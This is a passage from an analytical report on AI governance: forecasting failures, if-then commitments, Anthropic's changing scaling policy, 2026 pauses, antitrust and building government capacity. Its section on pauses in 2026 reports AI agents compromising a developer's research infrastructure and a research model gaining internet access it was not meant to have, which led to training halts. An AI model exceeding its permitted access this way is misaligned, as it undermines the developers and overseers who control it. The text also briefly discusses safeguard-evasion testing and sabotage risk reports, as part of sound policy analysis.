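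Both adjustments are reasonable, and the early studies were probably wrong to treat reported deaths as the true death toll. But analysts chose the adjustments after they knew how the pandemic had gone, and choosing a different date or country reverses the result. The evidence suggests that preparation helped somewhat, particularly at the start, but that the index was a poor guide to which governments would do well. The index measured laboratories, staff and plans, but could not measure whether leaders would listen to their scientists.

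Preparation also helped more when it did not depend on guessing which disease would come. The UK's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning had concentrated on influenza. In response to a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea created a legal route for approving new diagnostic tests for any disease in an emergency. It used this route to approve its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020.

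Governments have also done harm by acting on false alarms. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, several hundred developed a paralysing illness called Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the epidemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the episode for the government, criticised officials for deciding on manufacture and mass vaccination together. The officials could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

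### Mining the deep seabed

Rules are harder to judge than forecasts because a rule based on a bad prediction can still do some good. The regime for mining the international seabed is an ambitious attempt to govern an industry before it exists.

In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start collecting manganese nodules soon. These potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor are rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. One of the most visible signs of a coming industry was the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes had built it to mine nodules.

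The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared deep-seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind and set up an international authority to manage them. Its detailed rules would have required companies to offer their technology for sale to the authority's own mining enterprise and to pay $1 million a year before they had produced anything. The rules also limited output, using a formula based on world demand for nickel, to protect countries with mines on land.

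Negotiators of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea correctly foresaw that countries would dispute who owned the nodules on the deep seabed, and that an agreement would be easier before anyone had started mining. The principle that no state can claim the deep seabed has survived, as has the International Seabed Authority. The negotiators were wrong about the economics. Metal prices fell, companies lost interest, and by the end of 2025 commercial mining in international waters had still not begun. The negotiators also did not foresee the value of deep-sea life. Scientists discovered the animals around hydrothermal vents in 1977, while the talks were under way, but the convention's rules for the international seabed cover only minerals. Governments had to adopt a separate treaty in 2023 to deal with the genetic material of deep-sea organisms.

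The United States voted against the convention, and almost no industrialised country ratified it in its original form. In 1994 governments agreed to set aside the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the $1 million fee. Most industrialised countries then joined, but the United States has still not ratified the convention. The correction came twelve years after signature. That delay would have done far more harm if companies had begun mining in the 1980s, when the countries most able to mine were outside the system. Governments had time to correct the rules because the regime's central prediction, that mining would begin soon, was wrong.

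### Home taping

Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their capacity before they regulate AI in detail, and they use the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a warning. Record companies feared that digital tape would let anyone make perfect copies of a recording, and then perfect copies of those. The Act required digital recorders to block copies of copies. It also charged makers and importers 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media for the music industry, and in return protected people from lawsuits for copying music at home.

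Congress was right that cheap, perfect copying would threaten record companies, but the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital audio recorders, and within a few years people were copying music on personal computers and sharing it online. Winter and Bullock describe the Act as mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

The legislators knew that computers could copy music, but they left ordinary computers out of the Act, and the computer industry had wanted no part of the scheme. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover an early portable MP3 player and observed that the loophole for computers seemed deliberate. Better foresight might therefore not have produced a better law, because Congress was writing down a bargain between the industries that had negotiated it.

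The Act did little harm. Congress never had to undo it, and digital tape failed with consumers anyway. Its larger flaw was that it settled nothing about online copying, so record companies went on to sue tens of thousands of individuals.

### A $100 million threshold

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required safety measures from developers of the most powerful AI models. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The drafters expected the computing threshold to become outdated, and allowed a state agency to change it from 2027 onward. They fixed the cost threshold in the bill, apart from an adjustment for inflation.

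The dollar figure was a sensible way to spare small companies, as intended, but a much worse measure of danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If the price of computation stayed the same, matching a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost $33 million in 2025, $11 million in 2026 and less than $4 million in 2027. The law would still have covered the newest models, since companies spend more each year, but within a year a model with an ability that worried legislators in 2024 would have cost too little to be covered.

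Two developments soon showed the weakness of limits based on training. In September 2024, after the legislature had voted, OpenAI released a model that gave better answers by doing more computation while answering, which such limits do not count. In December, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a competitive model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research.

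Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The veto meant there was no law to correct, but it left the state without one until he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 dropped the training-cost test and applies its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It asks a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Revenue may also prove a poor guide to danger, but it does identify companies that can afford to comply.

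### The EU AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It placed strict duties on systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and hardly any on most others. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify.

Governments began to discuss such models later that year, so ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not surprise everyone, but it made the models more important. Parliament added duties for their developers in 2023. France, Germany and Italy objected that November, and their opposition nearly prevented a final deal. The compromise presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and lets the Commission change that number without a new law.

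The Act came into force in August 2024, with most duties for high-risk uses due two years later. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready in time, and several countries were slow to appoint regulators. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Parliament and the member states also had to approve that change.

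The list of sensitive uses has held up fairly well. People still worry about automated hiring and credit decisions, as they did in 2021. The drafters did not foresee the form the technology would take, and they overestimated how fast standards bodies work. Changing the text before adoption took some months of difficult negotiation, whereas changing it afterwards required a second round of legislation. During that round, companies that had prepared for the original date could not be sure they had needed to.

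### What late action has cost

These four cases make early rules look bad. Governments have also waited far too long, sometimes when they already knew the danger.

Scientists understood from the first nuclear tests that explosions above ground scatter radioactive material. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as expected and contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died that year. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not ban atmospheric tests until August 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima.

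The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada nuclear tests alone would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer among Americans, with a range from 11,000 to 212,000. More than half the explosive power of all atmospheric tests came in 1961 and 1962, after a voluntary pause had broken down. A treaty signed in 1960 could have prevented most of that later testing.

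More research would not have brought the nuclear test ban forward much, because the delay came from a failure to settle the part of the problem that people already understood. The negotiators' main dispute was over how to verify a ban on underground tests, and they reached agreement when they left those tests out. France and China refused to join, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

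Excessive caution can also kill people, and those deaths should be counted alongside the ones caused by acting late. Watney thinks the same generation of nuclear policy went too far by making power stations almost impossible to build, and Winter and Bullock argue that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. That estimate depends on how many stations companies would have built under lighter rules, which nobody knows.

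Slow procedures cause harm even when the decision is right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the US Food and Drug Administration's slow schedules, which reportedly delayed the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines while people were dying every day.

### Which cases people remember

Foresight can look hopeless or excellent depending on which examples are chosen. Winter and Bullock support their view with a failed law on home taping, but a supporter of early regulation could cite asbestos or leaded petrol, where governments ignored warnings for decades. The seabed regime and the European and Californian rules are also familiar partly because governments revised or rejected them. Rules that work without controversy rarely become case studies, and nobody can identify the particular people a successful ban saved.

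In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made the limit law in 1990. No laboratory came close to it until 2016. The committee could not predict the techniques that would make this possible, but it foresaw that people would disagree about the moral status of embryos and would want a line that anyone could check. Some scientists now want to extend the limit to 28 days, and researchers can make embryo-like structures from stem cells that don't fit the old definition of an embryo well. Even so, the limit gave researchers a clear rule for about three decades.

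A 2013 European Environment Agency report contains one of the few tests of the claim that regulators often overreact. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four were false, including the 1976 swine flu. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question. This result weakens the idea that early warnings are usually wrong. But the study started from cases that critics had complained about, did not count unresolved cases as mistakes, and provided little evidence on whether the rules that followed were any good.

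A better study would list every technology law that one legislature passed in a given period, including the forgotten ones, along with the proposals that failed. Researchers would make the list before looking at how each law turned out, and scorers would judge each law's predictions without knowing who made them. Until someone does this for a large sample, claims that early rules usually fail or usually work will mostly reflect which examples the speaker knows.

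### Which features people could predict

Even biased examples allow comparisons between the parts of a single case, because the same people made all the guesses in it. In these cases people usually foresaw the conflict. Diplomats knew that countries would quarrel over the seabed, record companies knew that copying would reduce their sales, and Warnock's committee knew that embryo research would divide the public. They may have foreseen this because conflict depends on what people want, which changes more slowly than technology.

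Forecasters often foresaw the general direction of a technology as well. Asimov was right about screens on phones, and most forecasters in 2022 knew that AI would improve. Forecasters were much worse at predicting how fast a technology would develop and what it would cost. They also had trouble predicting which product would matter and whether voters or governments would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, who says AI's abilities grow faster than their everyday use, like a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The comparison fits driverless cars, his main example, but would have misled anyone forecasting AI companies' revenue in 2025.

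A rule is also less likely to hold up when it depends on several predictions. If it depends on three independent predictions, each with the 44% success rate that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein achieved together, the chance that all three are correct is under 9%. The seabed convention's production limits depended on mining starting soon, being profitable and threatening mines on land. The part of the convention that lasted was the principle that nobody owns the seabed, which depended on none of these.

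People writing rules for AI can apply the same test to each provision. They can be fairly confident that AI agents will sometimes cause serious harm, and that the developer, the user and the victim will each want someone else to pay. A law assigning liability relies on little more than those two predictions. A law that applies only to models above a certain training cost could become outdated sooner, because training costs may fall by two-thirds before the first case reaches court.

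## Making commitments that take effect later

Forecasters have been better at identifying a technology's dangers than at predicting when they will arise. Governments can partly avoid this problem by adopting a rule now that applies only once a stated event occurs, so nobody has to guess the year. But the people who made the rule may no longer want to follow it when the event occurs.

### Promises that people later want to break

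Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account of this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting the houses becomes the best policy. People know this in advance, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Its best plan has changed even though it has learned nothing new and still wants the same things. Economists call the original plan time-inconsistent.

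The usual remedy is a precommitment, a commitment made now that limits one's later choices. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some freedom to act. A general who burns the bridge behind his army convinces the enemy that his army will not retreat.

Suppose an AI developer promises to pause if its models become dangerous, and in return its rivals put off a risky project. Their restraint is worth 30 to the developer, and it would lose 20 by pausing. By the time the pause is due, the rivals have already held back, so the developer saves 20 by breaking its word. The rivals can foresee this, so they don't hold back. A penalty of 25 for breaking the promise would leave the developer 10 better off, because it would then keep its word and the rivals would believe it. But if outsiders could prove a breach only 40% of the time, the penalty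 would have to exceed 50 to deter one.

People also break promises for the good reason that they have learned something. A precommitment therefore makes sense where incentives are likely to change more than knowledge does. The principle that no small group may take control of a government is a good candidate, but a rule about what to include in training data is not, because researchers may soon change their minds about it.

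### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is made in advance and takes effect only when a stated condition, the trigger, occurs. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky works through one example. If an AI model could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help. Such commitments were mostly voluntary promises by companies at the time, but he thought governments and others could use them too, with different means of enforcement.

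Any such commitment needs five parts:

- The trigger is the event itself, here a model that can guide a novice.
- Measurement is how people find out that the event has occurred, for example by watching novices attempt harmless steps of similar difficulty with the model's help.
- The required action is what must then happen, such as withholding the model until its safeguards work.
- The enforcer is whoever can punish a developer that carries on regardless.
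- The route for revision is how people change the commitment if it turns out to be wrong.

A second essay on triggers from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests choosing events that would bring a plausible new danger to society and might require difficult safeguards. If the safeguards are easy, developers can adopt them now.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that these commitments require little until the trigger occurs, apart from the work of designing and running the tests. They therefore appeal to people who doubt that AI will advance quickly. It also means nobody finds out how strong a commitment is until keeping it becomes burdensome.

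How a commitment can be revised deserves as much care as what triggers it. In the example above, suppose there is a one in five chance that a pause would do serious damage by letting a reckless rival take the lead, and that the developer would then lose 100. If the penalty for breaking the promise is high enough to force a pause even then, the developer loses 36 on average by keeping it, more than the 30 it receives for making it. An independent panel that released the developer in only those cases would cut the average loss to 16. The rivals might offer less for a promise with this exception, say 24, but the developer would still gain 8 overall. If the developer could release itself, it would do so every time, and the rivals would offer nothing.

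### Measuring half of AI research

The trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed, AI automating 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers, sounds precise but has several meanings.

In a hypothetical laboratory, 60 people write code, 25 run experiments and 15 decide what to study. AI then takes over all the coding, and the 60 programmers move to the other two jobs. AI has automated 60% of the work, measured by the jobs people used to do. If the 15 who decide what to study each earn four times as much as anyone else, AI has automated only 41% of the work by value. If AI writes ten times as much code as the programmers did, it is doing 86% of the laboratory's work. But if slow experiments limit the whole project, research may be going little faster than before.

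OpenAI's figures are ambiguous in the same way. Its agents run for more hours than its staff work, but they finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. An official could use these figures to argue either that the trigger had occurred or that it had not.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has spent longer than most on this problem. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold also applies if AI's abilities start to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic has admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has had to clarify the second test twice. The February 2026 wording could have meant either that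 researchers had become twice as productive or that the pace of progress had doubled. These differ because, in the growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 68%. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. In July it excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

The July change matters a good deal. Suppose progress would have fallen by half without AI, and automated research restores the old rate. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, but the second test is not met. Relying on that test is acceptable for a government worried about having too little time to react, since the pace hasn't changed, but would be a mistake for one worried about how few people now control the research. Governments therefore have to decide what the trigger is for before they choose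 a measure.

Measurement also takes time. If AI's share of research rises steadily from 30% to 70% in a year, the results of a six-month study will show a share of 50% when the share is already 70%. Anyone who needs to act at 50% has to set the trigger at 30%.

One alternative is a simpler measure, the number of operations used in training. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a draft treaty from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would have governments monitor training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Inspectors can check these figures more easily than a share of labour, but the limits become outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then in just over two years a permitted run will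 achieve what used to take 10²⁵ operations. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods. The notes to a related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describe its numbers as guesses and suggest leaving the final ones out of the treaty text, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the details of nuclear inspections.

Developers can also tie the action to a trigger that is easier to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

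### A one-month convention

MacAskill has proposed using a trigger to start a decision procedure, meaning a rule about who decides and how, which leaves open what they decide. Forethought published the idea in January 2026 as work in progress that he did not plan to pursue. It would work as follows:

1. A panel of leading experts, guided by AI benchmarks, investment and economic data, declares that the intelligence explosion is beginning.
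2. The United States, which has promised this in advance, pauses frontier AI development for a month.
3. It hosts a convention during that month. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not try to steal AI models, though the United States would probably still have the final say.
4. The convention drafts treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once AI can staff an army.

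MacAskill wants the panel to act before one country has become far stronger than the rest, but late enough for AI to help with the drafting and for politicians to see what is coming. Because the change is gradual, declaring a starting point would also give governments a specific event they could respond to.

MacAskill lists ten subjects for the convention, which leaves three days for each. Delegates could finish treaties in that time only if they had already agreed on most of the text. He expects them to have done so, because people usually do most of the work on a new constitution before its convention meets. The proposal may therefore be most useful as a deadline that gives governments and think tanks a reason to start drafting.

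The American promise is harder to rely on, because a month's pause would give a leading country's rivals time to catch up or steal its models. MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft or a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that political leaders will be nervous about an upheaval that could remove them from power. He admits that the plan fails if the lead is too short. It would also come too late in an intelligence explosion that lasted only weeks, and add little to ordinary politics in one that lasted decades.

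One reader observed that some countries might offer larger concessions because they don't believe an intelligence explosion will happen. This would make the promises easier to obtain now, but a government that never expected to have to keep its promise is especially likely to break it. The reader also worried that everyone might wait for a declaration that never came and neglect the harm AI was doing in the meantime.

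Soon after the convention, the leading country might be strong enough to ignore the treaties it had signed. This is also why a power-sharing bargain has to come before the race is decided. MacAskill suggests that the treaties could require all further AI development to take place in an international project. This is better than relying on the winner's good faith, but it is a far larger concession than a month's pause. He regards passing substantive rules now as the most compelling alternative to his plan. Passing them now is safer for the few rules that already have wide support.

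### The Montreal Protocol

MacAskill mentions the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that succeeded where grander schemes for world government did not. In September 1987, its signatories agreed to halve their production and use of five CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the century. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet established its cause. Halving CFCs would not have stopped the damage from growing.

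The Montreal Protocol's negotiators made the treaty easy to tighten. Experts had to review the evidence at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members could then strengthen the limits on any chemical already covered, provided those members accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The change would bind every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical required an amendment that each country had to ratify. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries moved the date forward to 1996.

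In 1987, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on when they would review the evidence again and who could respond to it. The Protocol has no trigger, so they did not have to agree on how bad the evidence would have to become. For AI, this may work better than a threshold that nobody can measure, though the reviews would have to be more frequent. If technology advanced ten times faster, reviews held every four years would have to be held about every five months.

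Other conditions were also unusually favourable to the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries to comply. Anyone could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders could not use air samples to detect that a company had automated its research.

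### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was an if-then commitment, and for more than two years its central promise stayed in place. As Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put it, the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. Its details changed more often:

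| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and act autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards by itself; full tests every six months instead of three |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Promise to keep risk acceptable whatever other companies do removed; regular risk reports and public goals added |
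| April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; a trust that oversees the company may request outside reviews |
| May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised |
| July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; at least 200 employees, instead of most staff, see the full risk reports; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public version |

Some of these changes tightened the policy. The May 2025 change is harder to judge, because Anthropic argued that insiders had little to do with the dangers the standard addressed, but narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to apply it.

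Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for removing the main promise in February. The first was that models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available before a longer laboratory trial ended. The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was not yet achievable.

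All three problems were foreseeable in 2023, especially the third, because a company that promises to stop unless it does something impossible has promised to stop. Anthropic now argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace of AI development. That may well be true, but a rival could give the same reason for not stopping.

The policy achieved something while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though it was unsure that its model had crossed the threshold. These changes were demanding, but the company could make them without stopping development.

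The remaining commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its research threshold, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them. Neither promise applies when several companies have such models and one of those companies is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" pausing. If it went ahead mainly because others were doing the same, its board and the trust would have to approve the risk report.

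*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain promises the company will not fulfil. But GovAI fears that other developers will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's new public goals are easier to meet, because it chose ones it thought it could achieve. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards by October 2026, almost three months early. However, meeting every goal of this kind would not prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

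### Pauses in 2026

Several developers slowed down in 2026, but not because a model had crossed a threshold announced years before. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

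An incident is a good trigger in that there is little to argue about once it has happened. But it comes only after something has gone wrong, and the first serious failure of a much stronger model might be irreversible. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. The two pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a couple of weeks, but weak evidence that it would stop for a year because of a test result.

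On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, of six weeks, to the release of its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The pause applies to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so it need not slow research inside the company.

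*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading proves little, but it suggests that a short delay may cost a developer less than the competitive argument implies. Anthropic paused voluntarily, though it no longer promised to do so. But its rivals could not have planned around the delay, and developers cannot be persuaded to hold back in return for a pause they do not expect.

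Amodei wants the law to supply the missing commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including a "speed limit" to stop AI from taking over all of its own improvement. A legal limit would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, but legislators would still have to measure automated research.

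### Permission to slow down together

Developers that want to pause together may also need permission. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

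On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about most safety work, which each company can do alone, but an agreement to stop training is different because it limits what customers can buy.

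In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about this. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help, because regulators can say that they do not intend to sue, but they cannot stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case.

The Defense Production Act already allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The government did this for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. That would be a very long delay in an intelligence explosion.

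Congress could prepare an antitrust waiver now that would take effect only if a named official declared an emergency. The waiver could let companies agree on the length of a pause and the safety work to do during it, but not on prices, and could require government officials to attend the talks. Experts who oppose an exemption raise a serious concern that the largest companies could use a pause to hold back smaller competitors. A 90-day waiver would give the largest companies less opportunity to do this than a permanent one.

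Separate promises carry less legal risk than a joint agreement. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards doesn't require meeting with them. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests that AI researchers who want to boycott companies that cross certain red lines should make their pledges individually to avoid breaking antitrust law. The September lawsuit cites public statements as evidence of an agreement, so it will help show how safe separate promises are.

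### Cheating, outside checks and expiry dates

A company that would have to stop if it found a dangerous ability has a reason not to find it. It can choose easy tests, split a large training run into smaller ones, or keep people on to approve work that AI has done. Outside testers reduce this problem only if they also decide whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so the trust's power to request a review at other times is valuable.

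Outside enforcement has a similar limit. California now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they can rewrite those frameworks. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so a change could come without warning. A better rule would let developers strengthen their commitments immediately but make them wait six months before weakening them. Developers then couldn't drop a promise as soon as it became burdensome, and employees, customers and legislators would have time to object.

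MacAskill recommends sunset clauses, or expiry dates, for important commitments. Whether a commitment then ends can depend on which side is able to win a vote when the date arrives. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but it made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the rest until March 2020. The federal ban on assault weapons ended on schedule in 2004 because its supporters could not get a renewal through Congress.

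The default should therefore depend on who is likely to control that vote. An emergency pause or an antitrust waiver should end unless legislators renew it, because the companies and officials who benefit from it will be well placed to ask for more time. A ban on using AI to seize control of a government should have no expiry date, because the people it restrains may be the ones who decide whether to renew it.

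## Building government capacity before writing detailed rules

A law that takes effect when AI becomes dangerous is of little use if nobody in government can tell when that happens. Regulatory capacity means the staff, information, legal powers and money that a government needs to regulate well. Winter and Bullock want governments to build it now, while holding off on most detailed rules. They call this middle course "radical optionality".

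The main benefit of building capacity early is that every later rule takes less time to introduce. Suppose a government needs three years to hire experts and set up secure ways of testing models, then one more year to write a rule and bring it into force. If the rule must apply from the end of 2031 and the government has not prepared, it has to start by the end of 2027. If it already has the experts and testing systems, it can wait until the end of 2030 and write the rule with three more years of evidence.

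### Four assumptions

The case for radical optionality depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. This means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, or how best to gain their benefits and limit their risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
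4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) weakens the first assumption so that it requires only some possibility within about fifteen years. That seems reasonable, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. To support the third assumption, Winter and Bullock compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons, but it would probably have been foolish to write detailed rules before anyone was developing them. The comparison supports oversight at some point, but it isn't much help in deciding when oversight should begin.

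The argument for building capacity early depends mostly on the fourth assumption, that governments build it slowly. If a government could hire two hundred experts in a month, it would lose almost nothing by waiting. The late technical standards under the EU AI Act are one sign that institutions are slow.

### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock start with two duties to share information. A transparency duty requires a company to publish information such as its safety policy, so that academics and campaigners can examine it as well as the government. A reporting duty requires the company to give information to a government agency in confidence, which suits trade secrets and details that might help an attacker. An agency that begins collecting reports now learns to store and interpret them before its mistakes become dangerous.

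The Biden administration proposed a reporting duty of this kind. By one estimate, it would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months about topics such as safety tests and model security. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the proposal's legal basis, the Defense Production Act. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

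Audits come next, because a company may leave things out of its own reports. An auditor would check whether the company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. The second check will be much easier, but it isn't sufficient, because the plan itself may be poor.

Employees often know about a danger before any auditor does. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. This matters because a dangerous release can be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.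 EU rules generally protect people who report violations but not those who report lawful dangers.

Agencies also have to pass information to each other and to allies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute sometimes test models together before release. In an emergency, officials would need secure channels they had already used, because a dozen agencies could not negotiate access rules in a week.

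To keep a law from going out of date, legislators can let an agency define which models it covers, instead of writing a fixed threshold into the text as SB 1047 did. The EU AI Act leaves regulators much of the decision about which models pose a systemic risk, but they can't change the fact that the Act applies to models rather than to the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, and changing a threshold can't settle that. Delegation also weakens democratic accountability, because voters cannot remove the officials who write the definitions. In the US, the Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress may delegate. Winter and Bullock would keep each delegated power narrow and under the supervision of elected politicians.

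They also want governments to test models themselves, pay for independent testers and help companies guard their models against theft. Security directly preserves options, because a government cannot control how people use a model once another country has stolen it. The US government could write voluntary security standards and then make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does for its suppliers' cybersecurity.

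All of this depends on good people, and Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. According to Bullock, Meta has offered AI researchers ten-figure pay packages. No ministry can match that, but governments could hire faster and create a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. Britain's institute receives about ten times as much funding as CAISI and has made recruiting from leading AI companies one of its official targets. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the companies are also drawing professors and students out of universities. Governments may therefore find fewer independent experts to hire later.

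### What a 5% chance is worth

The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over.

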